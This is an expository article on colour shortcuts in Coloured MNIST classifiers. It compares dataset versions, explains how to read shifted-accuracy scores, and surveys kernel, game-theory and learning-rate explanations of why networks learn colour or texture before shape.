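# Colour shortcuts in digit classifiers and the input-gradient penalties used against them

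## Coloured digits, shortcuts and input gradients

A colour shortcut arises when a neural network that should recognise objects by their shape learns to use their colour instead, because colour happened to predict the right answer in its training images. The network then fails when the colours change. Researchers mostly study the problem on handwritten digits, where they add the colours themselves and so know exactly how well colour predicts the label. One remedy adds a term to the training loss, the number that training reduces, which ordinarily measures only how wrong the network's answers are. The added term grows with the network's sensitivity to the colour channels of its input, measured by a derivative called the input gradient.

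### MNIST and the ink mask

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten numerals from 0 to 9. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) gives the usual split of 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with one number per pixel that can be scaled to run from 0 for blank background to 1 for full ink.

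A colour image holds three numbers at every pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and these three layers are its channels. Copying an MNIST grid unchanged into all three channels gives a grey digit: three channels, no colour. To colour the digit, one multiplies each copy by its own constant:

x(c, p) = a(c) · m(p)

Here p is the pixel and c is the channel. The ink mask m(p) is the amount of ink in the pixel, and the colour vector a = (a(red), a(green), a(blue)) is the same across the whole image. In an orange digit with a = (1, 0.5, 0), a pixel with 0.8 ink has the values (0.8, 0.4, 0), and a faint pixel at the edge of the stroke, with 0.2 ink, has the values (0.2, 0.1, 0). The red value is twice the green value in both pixels. Blank pixels stay black because m(p) is zero there.

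In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) build their digits this way, repeating the monochrome image across channels and multiplying it by a colour vector. Their "colours" have 50 channels instead of three, and they subtract 0.5 from the ink values before multiplying, so the background carries colour too.

The formula separates two kinds of information. Any single inked pixel gives away the colour, but it takes many pixels together to show a shape, a point that Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use in designing their own remedy. A channel statistic is a quantity computed from the colour channels without regard to spatial arrangement, such as the mean of the red channel. For a coloured digit that mean equals a(red) times the average ink in the image. Divide it by the mean of the green channel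 and the ink cancels, which leaves a(red)/a(green) and no trace of which digit it was. One could shuffle all 784 pixels and every channel statistic would stay the same, though the digit would be gone. (A single mean, before any division, does carry a weak hint of the digit, because an 8 takes more ink than a 1.)

### Shortcuts and shifted accuracy

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word, with a slightly different emphasis, for the rules that a network builds on such features: "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but fail under harder test conditions.

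Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, put a number on how tempting a feature is. They define the bias of a dataset towards a feature Z as

bias = I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, meaning the information needed to pin it down, and I(Z; Y) is the mutual information, the part of it that Z supplies. The ratio is 1 when colour settles the label completely and 0 when colour is no help. In their version of coloured MNIST each class has a mean colour, and every digit gets a colour drawn from a normal distribution around that mean. Widening the distribution makes the classes overlap in colour and lowers the bias.

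They then trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, on the coloured digits and tested it on both coloured digits and the original grey ones. Under the strongest colour bias, its accuracy stayed high on the coloured test set but fell close to 10% on the grey digits, which is chance with ten classes. The coloured test set had the same link between colour and label as the training set, so it could not expose the problem, and collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped either.

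We therefore need shifted accuracy, which is accuracy on test data in which the link between colour and label has changed or reversed. The result depends a good deal on the kind of shift. Galstyan and colleagues kept only the digits 5, 6 and 9, gave each digit two colours in training, and prepared three evaluation sets. One had the training colours, one had six new colours, and one had the training colours swapped among the digits. An ordinary network was perfect on the training colours, sometimes better than chance on the new ones, and always worse than chance on the swapped ones. This makes sense because the network has learned to associate each swapped colour with a specific wrong digit, whereas a new colour may not suggest any particular digit.

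The experiment by Galstyan and colleagues also shows how much a score on shifted data can depend on how researchers choose their settings. Their own remedy was a loss term that discourages the network's internal representation from carrying information about colour. When they picked the saved network with the best accuracy on familiar colours, it scored 100% on those colours, 79.77% on new colours and 34.31% on swapped ones, which is about chance for three classes. When they picked by accuracy on the new colours instead, the same method scored 96.01%, 96.39% and 95.93%. A researcher without shifted data could not have identified the better network, and Galstyan and colleagues admit that they found no reliable procedure for doing so.

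### Three ways to colour the digits

**Ten-colour MNIST.** Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class a distinct colour in training and inverted the colours at test. Colour and shape both identify the digit in the training images, so the labels favour neither. They call the task a toy because it could be solved by first reducing the images to one channel. It is useful for measuring how far a network depends on colour.

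Random guessing scores 10%, but a classifier that relies on colour alone scores lower when the test colours are inverted. Given a 3 whose inverted colour is closest to the training colour of the 7s, it answers 7. It is wrong every time unless a digit's inverted colour is closest to the training colour of its own class. Rieger and colleagues' ordinary network averaged 0.2% over thirty runs. A score near 0% is therefore good evidence of reliance on colour, and much better evidence than a score near 10% would be.

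A network that gives the same answer to every image scores about 10%, because about a tenth of the test images show any given digit. Rieger and colleagues note in their supplement that some penalised networks reached 10% only in this way. A rise from 0.2% to 10% can therefore mean that the network has stopped classifying altogether, but it could also mean that the network uses shape on one image in ten and colour on the rest. Accuracy on digits in their training colours distinguishes the two cases, because the constant network scores about 10% there as well, while the colour-dependent one scores close to 100%.

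In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) loosened the link between colour and class. They also chose ten mean colours, one per class, but drew the colour of each training digit from a normal distribution around its class mean. They varied the variance from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005, with smaller values linking colour more tightly to class. For each test digit, they picked one of the ten means at random and drew a colour around it.

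The mean colour of the 1s is a teal with RGB values (0, 128, 128), and that of the 3s is a blue (0, 149, 182). On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 0.23 apart, and a variance of 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14. If the variances refer to that scale, a classifier that saw only colour and had to choose between 1 and 3 would be wrong about one time in five, even at the smallest variance. Shape is therefore somewhat useful during training here, whereas it is hardly useful when every class has a single fixed colour.

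Random test colours also change how scores should be interpreted. A colour-only classifier is right whenever the random colour happens to be that of the true class, about one time in ten. Its accuracy is therefore roughly 10%, the same as for guessing or always giving one answer, and scores near 0% should not occur. To distinguish these cases, Kim and colleagues recoloured the test digits around one mean colour at a time and used confusion matrices, tables of the true digit against the predicted one. The ordinary network's matrices showed vertical stripes because, for a given colour, its answers fell mostly in the same few columns whatever the digit. The stripes for the colours of 1 and 3 partly coincided, as expected for two such similar colours. A network that always gave the same answer would also produce a stripe, but it would be the same stripe for every colour.

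Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, reused this recipe with standard deviations from 0 to 0.05, whereas Kim and colleagues reported variances. A standard deviation of 0.05 is a variance of 0.0025, an eighth of the smallest that Kim and colleagues used. At a standard deviation of zero, each class has exactly one colour.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out a problem with the obvious baseline, a network trained on coloured digits converted to grey. The conversion replaces the colour vector with a weighted sum of its three entries and multiplies the ink mask by that sum, so digits of a class with a bright colour become bright grey. Brightness therefore remains as a shortcut. The original MNIST digits do not have this problem.

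**Two-colour MNIST.** *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed a training method for data from several sources, introduced a version with two classes and deliberately unreliable labels. The construction runs as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one on which training and testing both rely.
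3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with some probability. In the two training sets, or environments, this probability is 0.2 and 0.1. In the test environment it is 0.9.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of the images in all three sets.

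*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, which makes the reference scores easy to derive. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every environment, and it can't do better because some labels are flipped. A classifier that uses only colour scores 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) reports the same test figures for both. Random guessing scores 50%, and a constant answer scores roughly the same.

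Colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, and the gap is larger than the accuracies suggest. On the bias measure of Li and Vasconcelos, colour scores about 0.39 on the pooled training data and the digit group about 0.19. When the two disagree, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to always follow colour. In this respect two-colour MNIST is harsher than the ten-colour version, because a network that relies on shape has lower training accuracy than one that relies on colour.

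In-between scores can be read with a little arithmetic. Suppose that a network follows shape in a fraction f of the cases where shape and colour conflict, and follows colour in the others. If its choice has nothing to do with which cue is right, its expected test accuracy is

10% + 65% × f

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the ordinary network reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, which gives an f of about 0.11, meaning that it followed shape in about one conflict in nine. The training figure is above the 85% that colour alone can give, so the network had probably also memorised some images with their flipped labels. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% at test, which is the realistic ceiling for this type of network. A test score of 50% is ambiguous, because it could come from a network that follows shape in about 60% of conflicts or from one that has learned nothing.

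A network can score low on reversed colours and still have learned something about shape. Ramé and colleagues report that ordinary training scores 14.0% on the coloured test digits but 71.0% when the test digits are grey. The usual training loss may explain this, because it rewards well-calibrated confidence as well as right answers. On the training data, the label suggested by colour is correct about 94% of the time when shape agrees and about 65% when it does not, so learning shape lowers the loss even when it never changes the answer. By contrast, on the strongly biased digits of Li and Vasconcelos, the network did little better than guessing once the colour was removed.

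| Version | Colours at test | Constant answer | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-colour MNIST, as in Rieger and colleagues | inverted | about 10% | near 0% | near 100% |
| Random test colours, as in Kim and colleagues | one of ten means at random | about 10% | about 10% | near 100% |
| Two-colour MNIST, as in *Invariant Risk Minimization* | agree with 10% of labels | about 50% | 10% | 75% |

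### Why scores do not carry over from one version to another

A score of 10% can mean a collapsed network, ordinary reliance on colour, or complete reliance on colour, depending on the row of the table. A score of 70% is close to the best possible on two-colour MNIST but mediocre on the other two versions. Readers cannot tell from the name "Colored MNIST" which version a result comes from, and there are more versions than these three.

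*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) classifies digits as even or odd instead of low or high, and colours either the digit or the background. The ink-mask formula doesn't apply to coloured backgrounds without modification, because the colour is outside the ink. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) adds three variants that differ in how colour becomes linked to the label. In one, the experimenters draw colours uniformly at random and then select which digit–colour pairs enter the data, so that the probability of a label given the coloured image is the same in training and at test. The trouble in the original two-colour version comes from a change in that probability between training and test.

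Versions of Colored MNIST that are supposed to copy the original still differ. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) says it uses exactly the original two-colour environments, with 30,000 images in each training set, while *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) follows the same flipping scheme with 25,000. Ramé and colleagues kept the original network and settings, yet their ordinary network scored 14.0% at test, compared with 17.1% in the original. Elsewhere in the same paper, ordinary training on Colored MNIST scores 57.8%, but that result comes from DomainBed, a benchmark suite with its own training procedure, and the researchers chose settings using validation data distributed like the test data. A gain of a few points, or even forty, therefore means little unless both numbers are known to come from the same construction and protocol.

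### Input gradients and attributions

Shifted accuracy reveals a shortcut only after training, and measuring it requires shifted data. A penalty needs a quantity that can be computed during training from the training images alone.

The input gradient is the derivative of a network's output, such as its score for the class "3", with respect to each input value. Each number in the gradient measures how fast the score would change if one input value rose by a tiny amount and the others stayed fixed. A three-channel MNIST image has 784 pixels with three values each, so the gradient of one score is a list of 2,352 numbers.

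Two pixels and one channel are enough for an example. Let the output be

f = 2·x₁ + 4·x₁·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the two pixel values. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 2 + 4·x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 4·x₁. Take an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, so that the second pixel is blank. The output is 1 and the input gradient is (2, 2). As a check, raise x₂ from 0 to 0.1: the output goes from 1 to 1.2, a change of 0.1 × 2.

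If the second pixel also contains ink, with x₂ = 0.5, the gradient becomes (4, 2). The first pixel now matters twice as much, even though the formula is the same, because its effect depends on the second pixel's value. Pixels also interact in this way in neural networks, so an input gradient is always specific to one image.

The input gradient is easy to confuse with the gradient used in training, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). Ramé and colleagues' method compares weight gradients between training environments and does not constrain input gradients, although their paper's subtitle includes the word "gradient".

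An attribution is a score for how much an input value contributed to the output. Many attribution methods multiply the gradient by a change in the input, usually the difference between the actual value and a reference value. For the image (0.5, 0) and an all-black reference, the attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first pixel and 2 × 0 = 0 for the second. Both pixels have the same gradient, but the second gets zero because it matches the reference. Against an all-white reference, its attribution would be 2 × (0 − 1) = −2. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, while the attribution also depends on the pixel's value and the reference.

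Simple attributions of this kind may not sum to the output. For the image (0.5, 0.5), they are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which sum to 3, but the output is 2. Averaging each derivative along the straight line from the black reference to the image corrects this. The averages are 3 and 1, so the attributions become 1.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2. Other attribution methods do not use derivatives, including contextual decomposition, which Rieger and colleagues use. As the image passes forward through the network's layers, this method splits the output into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a remainder, and it can score a group of pixels as a whole.

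## Why networks learn colour and texture before shape

A network can identify a digit's colour with a single weighted sum. The mean of the red channel minus that of the green is positive for any red digit and negative for any green one, wherever the ink lies. No such sum separates a 3 from an 8, because the strokes that close the left side of an 8 distinguish it only by their position, and in a slanted or shifted digit the same pixels may belong to another stroke.

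### A single training step

Colour also has a head start in training. Consider a classifier with one weight per input value, all of them zero at first. Label the digits 5–9 as y = +1 and the digits 0–4 as y = −1, and suppose that the two groups are equally common, with every high digit pure red and every low digit pure green. Under a squared-error loss, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of y · x(c, p) over the training images. If M₊(p) and M₋(p) are the average ink at pixel p in the high and low digits, the changes are proportional to

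red weight at p: +½ M₊(p)

green weight at p: −½ M₋(p)

The difference between the two weights, ½(M₊ + M₋), makes the output respond to colour. Their sum, ½(M₊ − M₋), makes it respond to ink of either colour. At a pixel with average ink of 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other, the response to colour is nine times the response to ink. The colour contributions of all the images add up, but the shape contributions largely cancel because high and low digits have ink in many of the same places.

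After this one step, every red digit has a positive score and every green digit a negative one, as long as its ink has any overlap with the average ink of its group. The classifier then labels every training image correctly, but it would mislabel every digit if the colours were swapped. No misclassified training images are left to push the weights towards shape.

### The neural tangent kernel

The same reasoning carries over to networks with many layers by way of the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a small training step on one image changes the output for another:

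K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

Here ∇f(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to all the network's weights (not the input gradient), and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the products. In a very wide linear network, one with no nonlinear operation between its layers, the kernel is proportional to the inner product of the two images themselves. For digits built from a colour vector and an ink mask, that product is

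⟨x, x′⟩ = (a · a′) × Σ m(p) m′(p)

with the sum running over all pixels. For a pure red digit and a pure green one the result is zero, so a training step on one leaves the other's score alone. For two red digits it is positive whenever their ink overlaps, whichever numerals they show. A step that raises the score of a red 3 therefore raises the score of a red 8 as well.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the kernel to work out which features a network learns first. They define a feature as an eigenfunction of the kernel. This is a function φ of the image that keeps its form when one averages it against the kernel over the data, and only changes in size by a factor λ, its eigenvalue:

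λ φ(x) = ∫ k(x, s) φ(s) dρ(s)

where ρ is the distribution of the data. One can split the labels of a training set into components that correspond to such features. If the loss is squared error and the kernel stays constant during training, as it does in the limit of infinite width, the remaining error in a component shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. A feature with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time.

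Their first proposition gives the eigenvalues for data that fall into clusters. Cluster k holds a share πₖ of the images, has the mean μₖ and scatters around it with variance σₖ² in every direction. The features are then weighted sums of pixel values, φ(x) = xᵀv/√λ, with eigenvalues

λ = σ̄² + a, where σ̄² = Σ πₖσₖ²

The vector v is an eigenvector of the matrix Σ πₖμₖμₖᵀ, and a is the matching eigenvalue. Scatter within the clusters adds the same amount to every direction. A direction gets more if it points towards the means of large clusters, and nothing extra if it is perpendicular to all the means. If the means are perpendicular to one another, the direction of μₖ gets an extra πₖ‖μₖ‖².

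Suppose there are two classes, and colour agrees with the label for 95% of the images in each. Each class has a large cluster with 47.5% of all images and a small one, where colour and label disagree, with 2.5%. If the four cluster means are perpendicular and of length 1, and σ̄² is 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.575 for a large cluster and 0.125 for a small one, so the network learns the large clusters 4.6 times as fast.

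Real coloured digits are a harder case because their cluster means are far from perpendicular. High digits are usually green and low digits rarely are, but the green low digits look, on average, much like the green high ones. The direction that separates these two clusters is the shape of the digit, and Lim and colleagues point out that such a direction has a small eigenvalue when clusters with opposite labels are this close together.

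### Why the colour weight persists

Learning colour first would do little harm if shape caught up later. The second proposition of Lim and colleagues concerns the weights that minimise the squared error once training is complete. If the output is a sum of terms wₖ · xᵀvₖ, and the clusters barely overlap, then

wₖ = E[y · xᵀvₖ] / λₖ

The numerator is the average product of the label and the image's position along vₖ. With perpendicular cluster means, the formula becomes

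wₖ = ± πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ̄² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

where the sign is that of the cluster's label. In the example above, the weight is 0.83 for a large cluster and 0.20 for a small one.

The difference comes from the scatter. A weight along the mean of a small cluster brings only the few images in that cluster closer to their labels, but scatter in the same direction disturbs the output for every image, so the least-squares solution keeps the weight low. If σ̄² falls from 0.1 to 0.001, both weights rise above 0.95 and the imbalance almost disappears. Lim and colleagues confirmed this with a two-layer nonlinear network trained on points in a plane. Its decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters when the clusters were wide and hardly moved when they were narrow.

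The claim about speed assumes a constant kernel, but the claim about final weights does not, because it describes the best linear solution however the network reaches it. Learning speed also doesn't determine influence. A cluster with a short mean, such as digits in a dim colour, has a small eigenvalue and is learned slowly, but it may still need a large weight.

Another explanation blames the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps enlarging the margin even after every answer is right, and Puli and colleagues (2023) traced shortcuts in linear networks mainly to this tendency. Their remedy, like an earlier method known as SD, adds a penalty on the size of the output:

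log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) + (λ/2) f(x)²

Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty strength λ (no longer an eigenvalue) grows without limit, the ratios between the weights approach those of the squared-error solution, which favours the large clusters. A strong penalty holds all outputs near zero, where the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the output has the same magnitude for every image, so the solution depends only on averages over the data. With a squared-error loss, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor and leaves the boundary in place. Controlling the margin therefore does not remove the effect, but it can change its size, since adding the penalty did move the boundary of their cross-entropy network.

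In one test on coloured digits, 95% of the digits 0–4 and 5% of the digits 5–9 were red, the rest were a second colour, and all the labels were correct. In the test set, colour was independent of digit group. A two-layer network reached about 92% test accuracy with cross-entropy, with squared error and with the margin penalty, compared with over 98% on ordinary MNIST. Colour alone would give 50%. If the network was right on nearly all images whose colour agreed with the label, it was right on roughly 84% of the rest, so it had learned a good deal about shape. Its test predictions matched colour better than the true label only early in training.

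Lim and colleagues also measured what they call availability, the degree to which a set of labels lines up with the large eigenvalues of the network's kernel:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where g is the list of labels and ‖K‖ the overall size of the kernel matrix. After 1,000 updates, the availability of the colour labels exceeded that of the true labels by 0.098 under cross-entropy, 0.083 under squared error and 0.073 with the margin penalty. In a related task, where a small patch in the corner of the image gave the label away, availability rose as the patch grew from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels. Colour covers every inked pixel, so in this respect it resembles a very large patch.

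The evidence from photographs is weaker. For bird and face images, Lim and colleagues chose the "shortcut labels" by inspecting which groups of test images the trained network got wrong, so the close match between those labels and its answers is expected. They also found a case where availability wrongly predicted which labels the network would follow. They shrank the birds in a set of photographs by 40% and trained a network from scratch to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The background had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's test answers followed the background more closely. The network began by answering "landbird" to every image because landbirds were the majority, and this temporarily favoured the true labels.

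Prior training can reverse the order, because whether colour is easier to learn than shape depends partly on what the network can already recognise. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell dogs from cats when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs bright. Starting from random weights, the network relied on the colour of the animal. When it had first been trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, the true labels had higher availability than colour, and the network relied mostly on them.

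### How much of the image is colour

If the cluster argument is right, a network will quickly learn whatever accounts for most of the variation between images. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) measured that variation on red and green digits in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. The task was again to separate 0–4 from 5–9. The labels were all correct, and colour matched the digit group in 90% of the images. The difference between the average red and green images explained 25.43% of the variance in pixel values, compared with 16.61% for the difference between the average low-digit and high-digit images.

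The gap between colour and shape is much wider than the difference between these two numbers. Nine in ten low digits are red, compared with one in ten high digits, so the average colours of the two groups differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the full difference between red and green. Variance scales with the square of this difference, so colour alone would make the digit groups account for 0.64 × 25.43%, or 16.3%, of the variance. That leaves well under 1% for the difference in shape between the groups. Shape is hard to see in the averages because digits with the same label, such as 0 and 4, have little else in common.

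Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the main directions of a two-layer network's kernel can differ from those of the pixel data. For a dataset with many near-identical images, the bound exceeds the largest possible difference, so it is of little use here. Their plots are more informative, showing that the two directions of greatest variation separate red from green in both the raw images and the untrained network's weight gradients.

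To be learned, a feature must correlate with the label as well as have large variance. If each digit gets a random colour, colour still accounts for much of the variation between images and still has a large eigenvalue, but its average product with the label is zero. The numerator in the formula for wₖ is then zero, so there is nothing to learn from colour. Mahdisoltani, Mahdisoltani and colleagues (2025) ran this control in *Through a Steerable Lens*. They gave each digit a random colour from a fixed palette and trained a classifier on the usual ten classes. They then computed how an image would have to change to look more like another digit to the classifier, and exaggerated that change until it was visible. The shape changed, but the colour channels stayed essentially the same.

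When every combination of digit and colour was instead made its own class, morphing towards a class of another colour added diffuse blobs of that colour, often outside the digit's outline. This difference from the control fits the theory, but the evidence is visual, with no accuracy figures. The morphing method also holds local contrast fixed and only moves strokes and edges, so it cannot easily fill a blank channel, which may partly explain why colour stayed constant in the control. Testing the same classifier on new colours would settle the question more directly.

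Colour can also predict the label exactly as well as shape does, as in ten-colour MNIST with one fixed colour per class. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2022) built training sets in which every cue, such as colour, shape, size or orientation, determined the label completely. They then tested the networks on images where the cues pointed to different labels. Networks mostly followed colour on simple drawn shapes, and in photographs of faces they leaned towards ethnicity over cues such as age. Scimeca and colleagues argue that far more settings of the weights implement a simple rule such as colour than a complex one such as shape, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. This explanation is compatible with the kernel account, which concerns how fast training proceeds rather than where it ends.

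### Input noise and batch size

Li and colleagues measure reliance on colour by comparing the network's predictions on pairs of images. When labels follow the digit group exactly, the measure reduces to the average of two error rates. The first is how often the network makes the same prediction for two images that share a colour but belong to different groups, and the second is how often it makes different predictions for two images that share a group but differ in colour. The score is 1 for a network that uses only colour and 0 for one that uses only shape.

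On clean images, Li and colleagues found that the network learned colour early in training and the digit group became dominant only later. Adding random pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 strengthened the shortcut, although the noise carried no information about the label. Two mechanisms could explain this.

As noise increases, weak patterns disappear before strong ones. Li and colleagues model the noise as a random matrix of strength σ added to the matrix of inner products between images. A pattern of strength β disappears from the leading directions if β is at most σ. Above that threshold, the squared overlap between the true and recovered patterns is 1 − σ²/β². With σ = 1, a colour pattern of strength 5 has a squared overlap of 0.96, while a shape pattern of strength 0.9 is lost. Noise in real pixels affects the inner products in a somewhat more complicated way, but patterns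 should disappear in a similar order.

Noise also makes images easier to memorise. A network that relies on colour cannot separate two red digits with different labels, so it needs another feature to fit the exceptions. If every image has its own random noise pattern, the network can use the noise to memorise the exceptions and lower the training loss without learning shape.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, smaller batches (fewer images per training step) weakened the shortcut. They explain this with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population. They assume that the network has separate parts for shape and colour. Each training image is a player, its strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly trains, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss after a step. The payoffs depend on how much training the shape part (w₁) and the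 colour part (w₂) have received so far, and on how much the two parts interfere with each other (γ).

The payoff formulas of Li and colleagues give the following values for w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, which plausibly represent early training with colour ahead.

| | Step trains the shape part | Step trains the colour part |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the shape strategy | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Image with the colour strategy | 0.3 | 0.6 |

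Images would gain most if they all had the shape strategy, because much of the possible gain from colour has already been made. But the shape strategy gives an individual image a larger gain than the colour strategy only when more than about 57% of the images have it.

In full-batch training, every step averages over the whole dataset. If all images start with the shape strategy, random switches by 43% of them are enough to tip the population towards colour, while the opposite change needs 57%. Li and colleagues prove that under conditions of this kind, and with rare random switches, the population ends up with the colour strategy in the long run. With small random batches, a few images with the shape strategy can land in the same batch and get the high payoff even when they are rare overall. For this case, they prove that the population ends up with the shape strategy in the long run, provided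 that it is the better one when all images share it and that the dataset is large enough.

This model of training relies on strong assumptions. To check whether a trained network had separate parts for digit group and colour, Li and colleagues froze it and refitted its last layer once to predict each, with a penalty that favours using few neurons. Of 32 neurons, the refitted layers used three to predict the digit group and a different one to predict colour. The penalty itself encourages such a sparse result, and the check covers only the last hidden layer, whereas the theory requires separate parts throughout the network.

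The comparison of batch sizes gives suggestive but indirect evidence. Li and colleagues trained one network on full batches and another on batches of 128, both to 100% training accuracy. After training, the weight gradients of the full-batch network still separated the images mainly by colour, while those of the small-batch network separated them mainly by digit group. The full-batch network scored 97.10% on the test images and the small-batch network 98.06%, but these images kept the usual link between colour and label, so colour alone would score about 90%. Even if every error fell on the tenth of the images with misleading colours, the networks would still have classified about 71% and 81% of those correctly, so both had evidently learned shape. The gap in shifted accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about ten points, or somewhat more if the errors were spread differently.

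### Large learning rates

The learning rate, the size of each training step, has a similar effect. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks on several datasets with a built-in shortcut, including a coloured MNIST in which colour was misleading on only 2.5% of the training images. They kept the learning rate constant and stopped when training accuracy reached 100%. Across datasets and types of network, larger learning rates gave higher accuracy on test sets where the shortcut no longer predicted the label, up to the point where training became unstable.

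Their explanation starts from the same observation as the others, that the network learns the easy cue first at any learning rate. A high learning rate then makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in its colour-based answers, including the wrong ones. Cross-entropy loss is high for confident errors. Suppose the network follows colour and gives every image an output of size 1. The loss is 0.31 where colour is right and 1.31 where it is wrong. If 2.5% of the images are misleading, they contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the outputs grow to size 5, the losses become 0.007 and 5.007, and the misleading images contribute about 95% of the total, so training then goes almost entirely towards correcting them.

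Barsbey and colleagues proved the general form of this calculation, in which the ratio between the two losses grows exponentially with the size of the outputs. They also found that the peak share of the loss due to misleading images during training correlated very strongly with final accuracy on the unbiased test set. On coloured MNIST, a network trained with a learning rate of 0.1 relied on colour at first and then moved away from it, while one trained with a rate of 0.001 moved away less. The correlation fits the mechanism but does not prove it, since a large learning rate changes many things at once.

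Larger learning rates and smaller batches both make training steps noisier, but the mechanisms proposed for the two findings differ. The game-theory account depends on random differences between batches and uses squared error. Barsbey and colleagues' account depends on how cross-entropy treats confident mistakes, and it could work without any randomness in the batches. Full-batch training with a large learning rate would help distinguish the two accounts. Barsbey and colleagues also compared large learning rates with changes to batch size, momentum and several penalties on the weights. A large learning rate did as well as or better than the alternatives when they judged accuracy, compressibility and use of the intended feature together.

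The margin penalty keeps outputs small, which limits confident mistakes and so reduces the pressure on the network to stop relying on colour. This may be one reason Lim and colleagues saw no gain from it on coloured digits.

### Texture and shape in photographs

Photographs rarely have one colour per class, and the corresponding debate about them has been over texture, the fine repeated pattern of a surface such as fur or skin. As with colour, a network can detect texture without relating distant parts of the image, because one small piece of elephant skin looks much like any other.

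The best-known test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images from 16 categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks had to name the category, and answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture were left out. People's remaining answers matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Training the same kind of network on repainted ImageNet photographs, in which texture no longer predicted the category, raised its figure to about 81%. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images at least as much as from the design of the network. Giving digits random colours works in a similar way, because colour then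 no longer helps a network classify them.

For several years researchers took this as evidence that convolutional networks are biased towards texture by nature. Burgert and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppress shape, texture or colour one at a time, rather than setting two cues against each other, and measure how much accuracy falls for both people and networks. They find that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet depend mostly on local shape, meaning edges and small contours, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this dependence. Models for medical images rely more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture.

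A cue-conflict image tests whether a network follows shape or texture when the two indicate different categories. The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue, so it leaves out how often the network matches neither. A network that answers by shape on 11% of the images, by texture on 39% and with an unrelated category on the other 50% scores 22%, the same as one that answers by shape on 22% and by texture on 78%. Repainting the images also affects the result, because it spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and can blur or break small contours that a network uses.

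Suppression measures how much a network's accuracy depends on a cue when no other cue conflicts with it. A network could lose most of its accuracy without local contours and only a little without texture, yet still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant when the cat's contours are damaged. However, it is difficult to suppress one cue without altering the others. Smoothing away texture also softens edges, and cutting an image into shuffled pieces destroys the overall shape but adds new edges between the pieces. The suppression and cue-conflict results can both be correct, but neither supports a general claim that networks "use texture" or "use shape" without naming the test.

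The training procedure matters on photographs too. From CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, Barsbey and colleagues selected the images that networks trained with a large learning rate were most likely to classify correctly when others failed. On these images, attributions for the networks trained with a small learning rate fell more on backgrounds and on the colour and texture of objects, while those for the networks trained with a large learning rate fell more on outlines. They also used a separate program to mark the background of each image across the whole datasets, and found that the share of attribution on the background fell as the learning rate rose. Results on ImageNet pointed in the same direction. Two networks with the same design and training images can therefore differ in how much they rely on texture.

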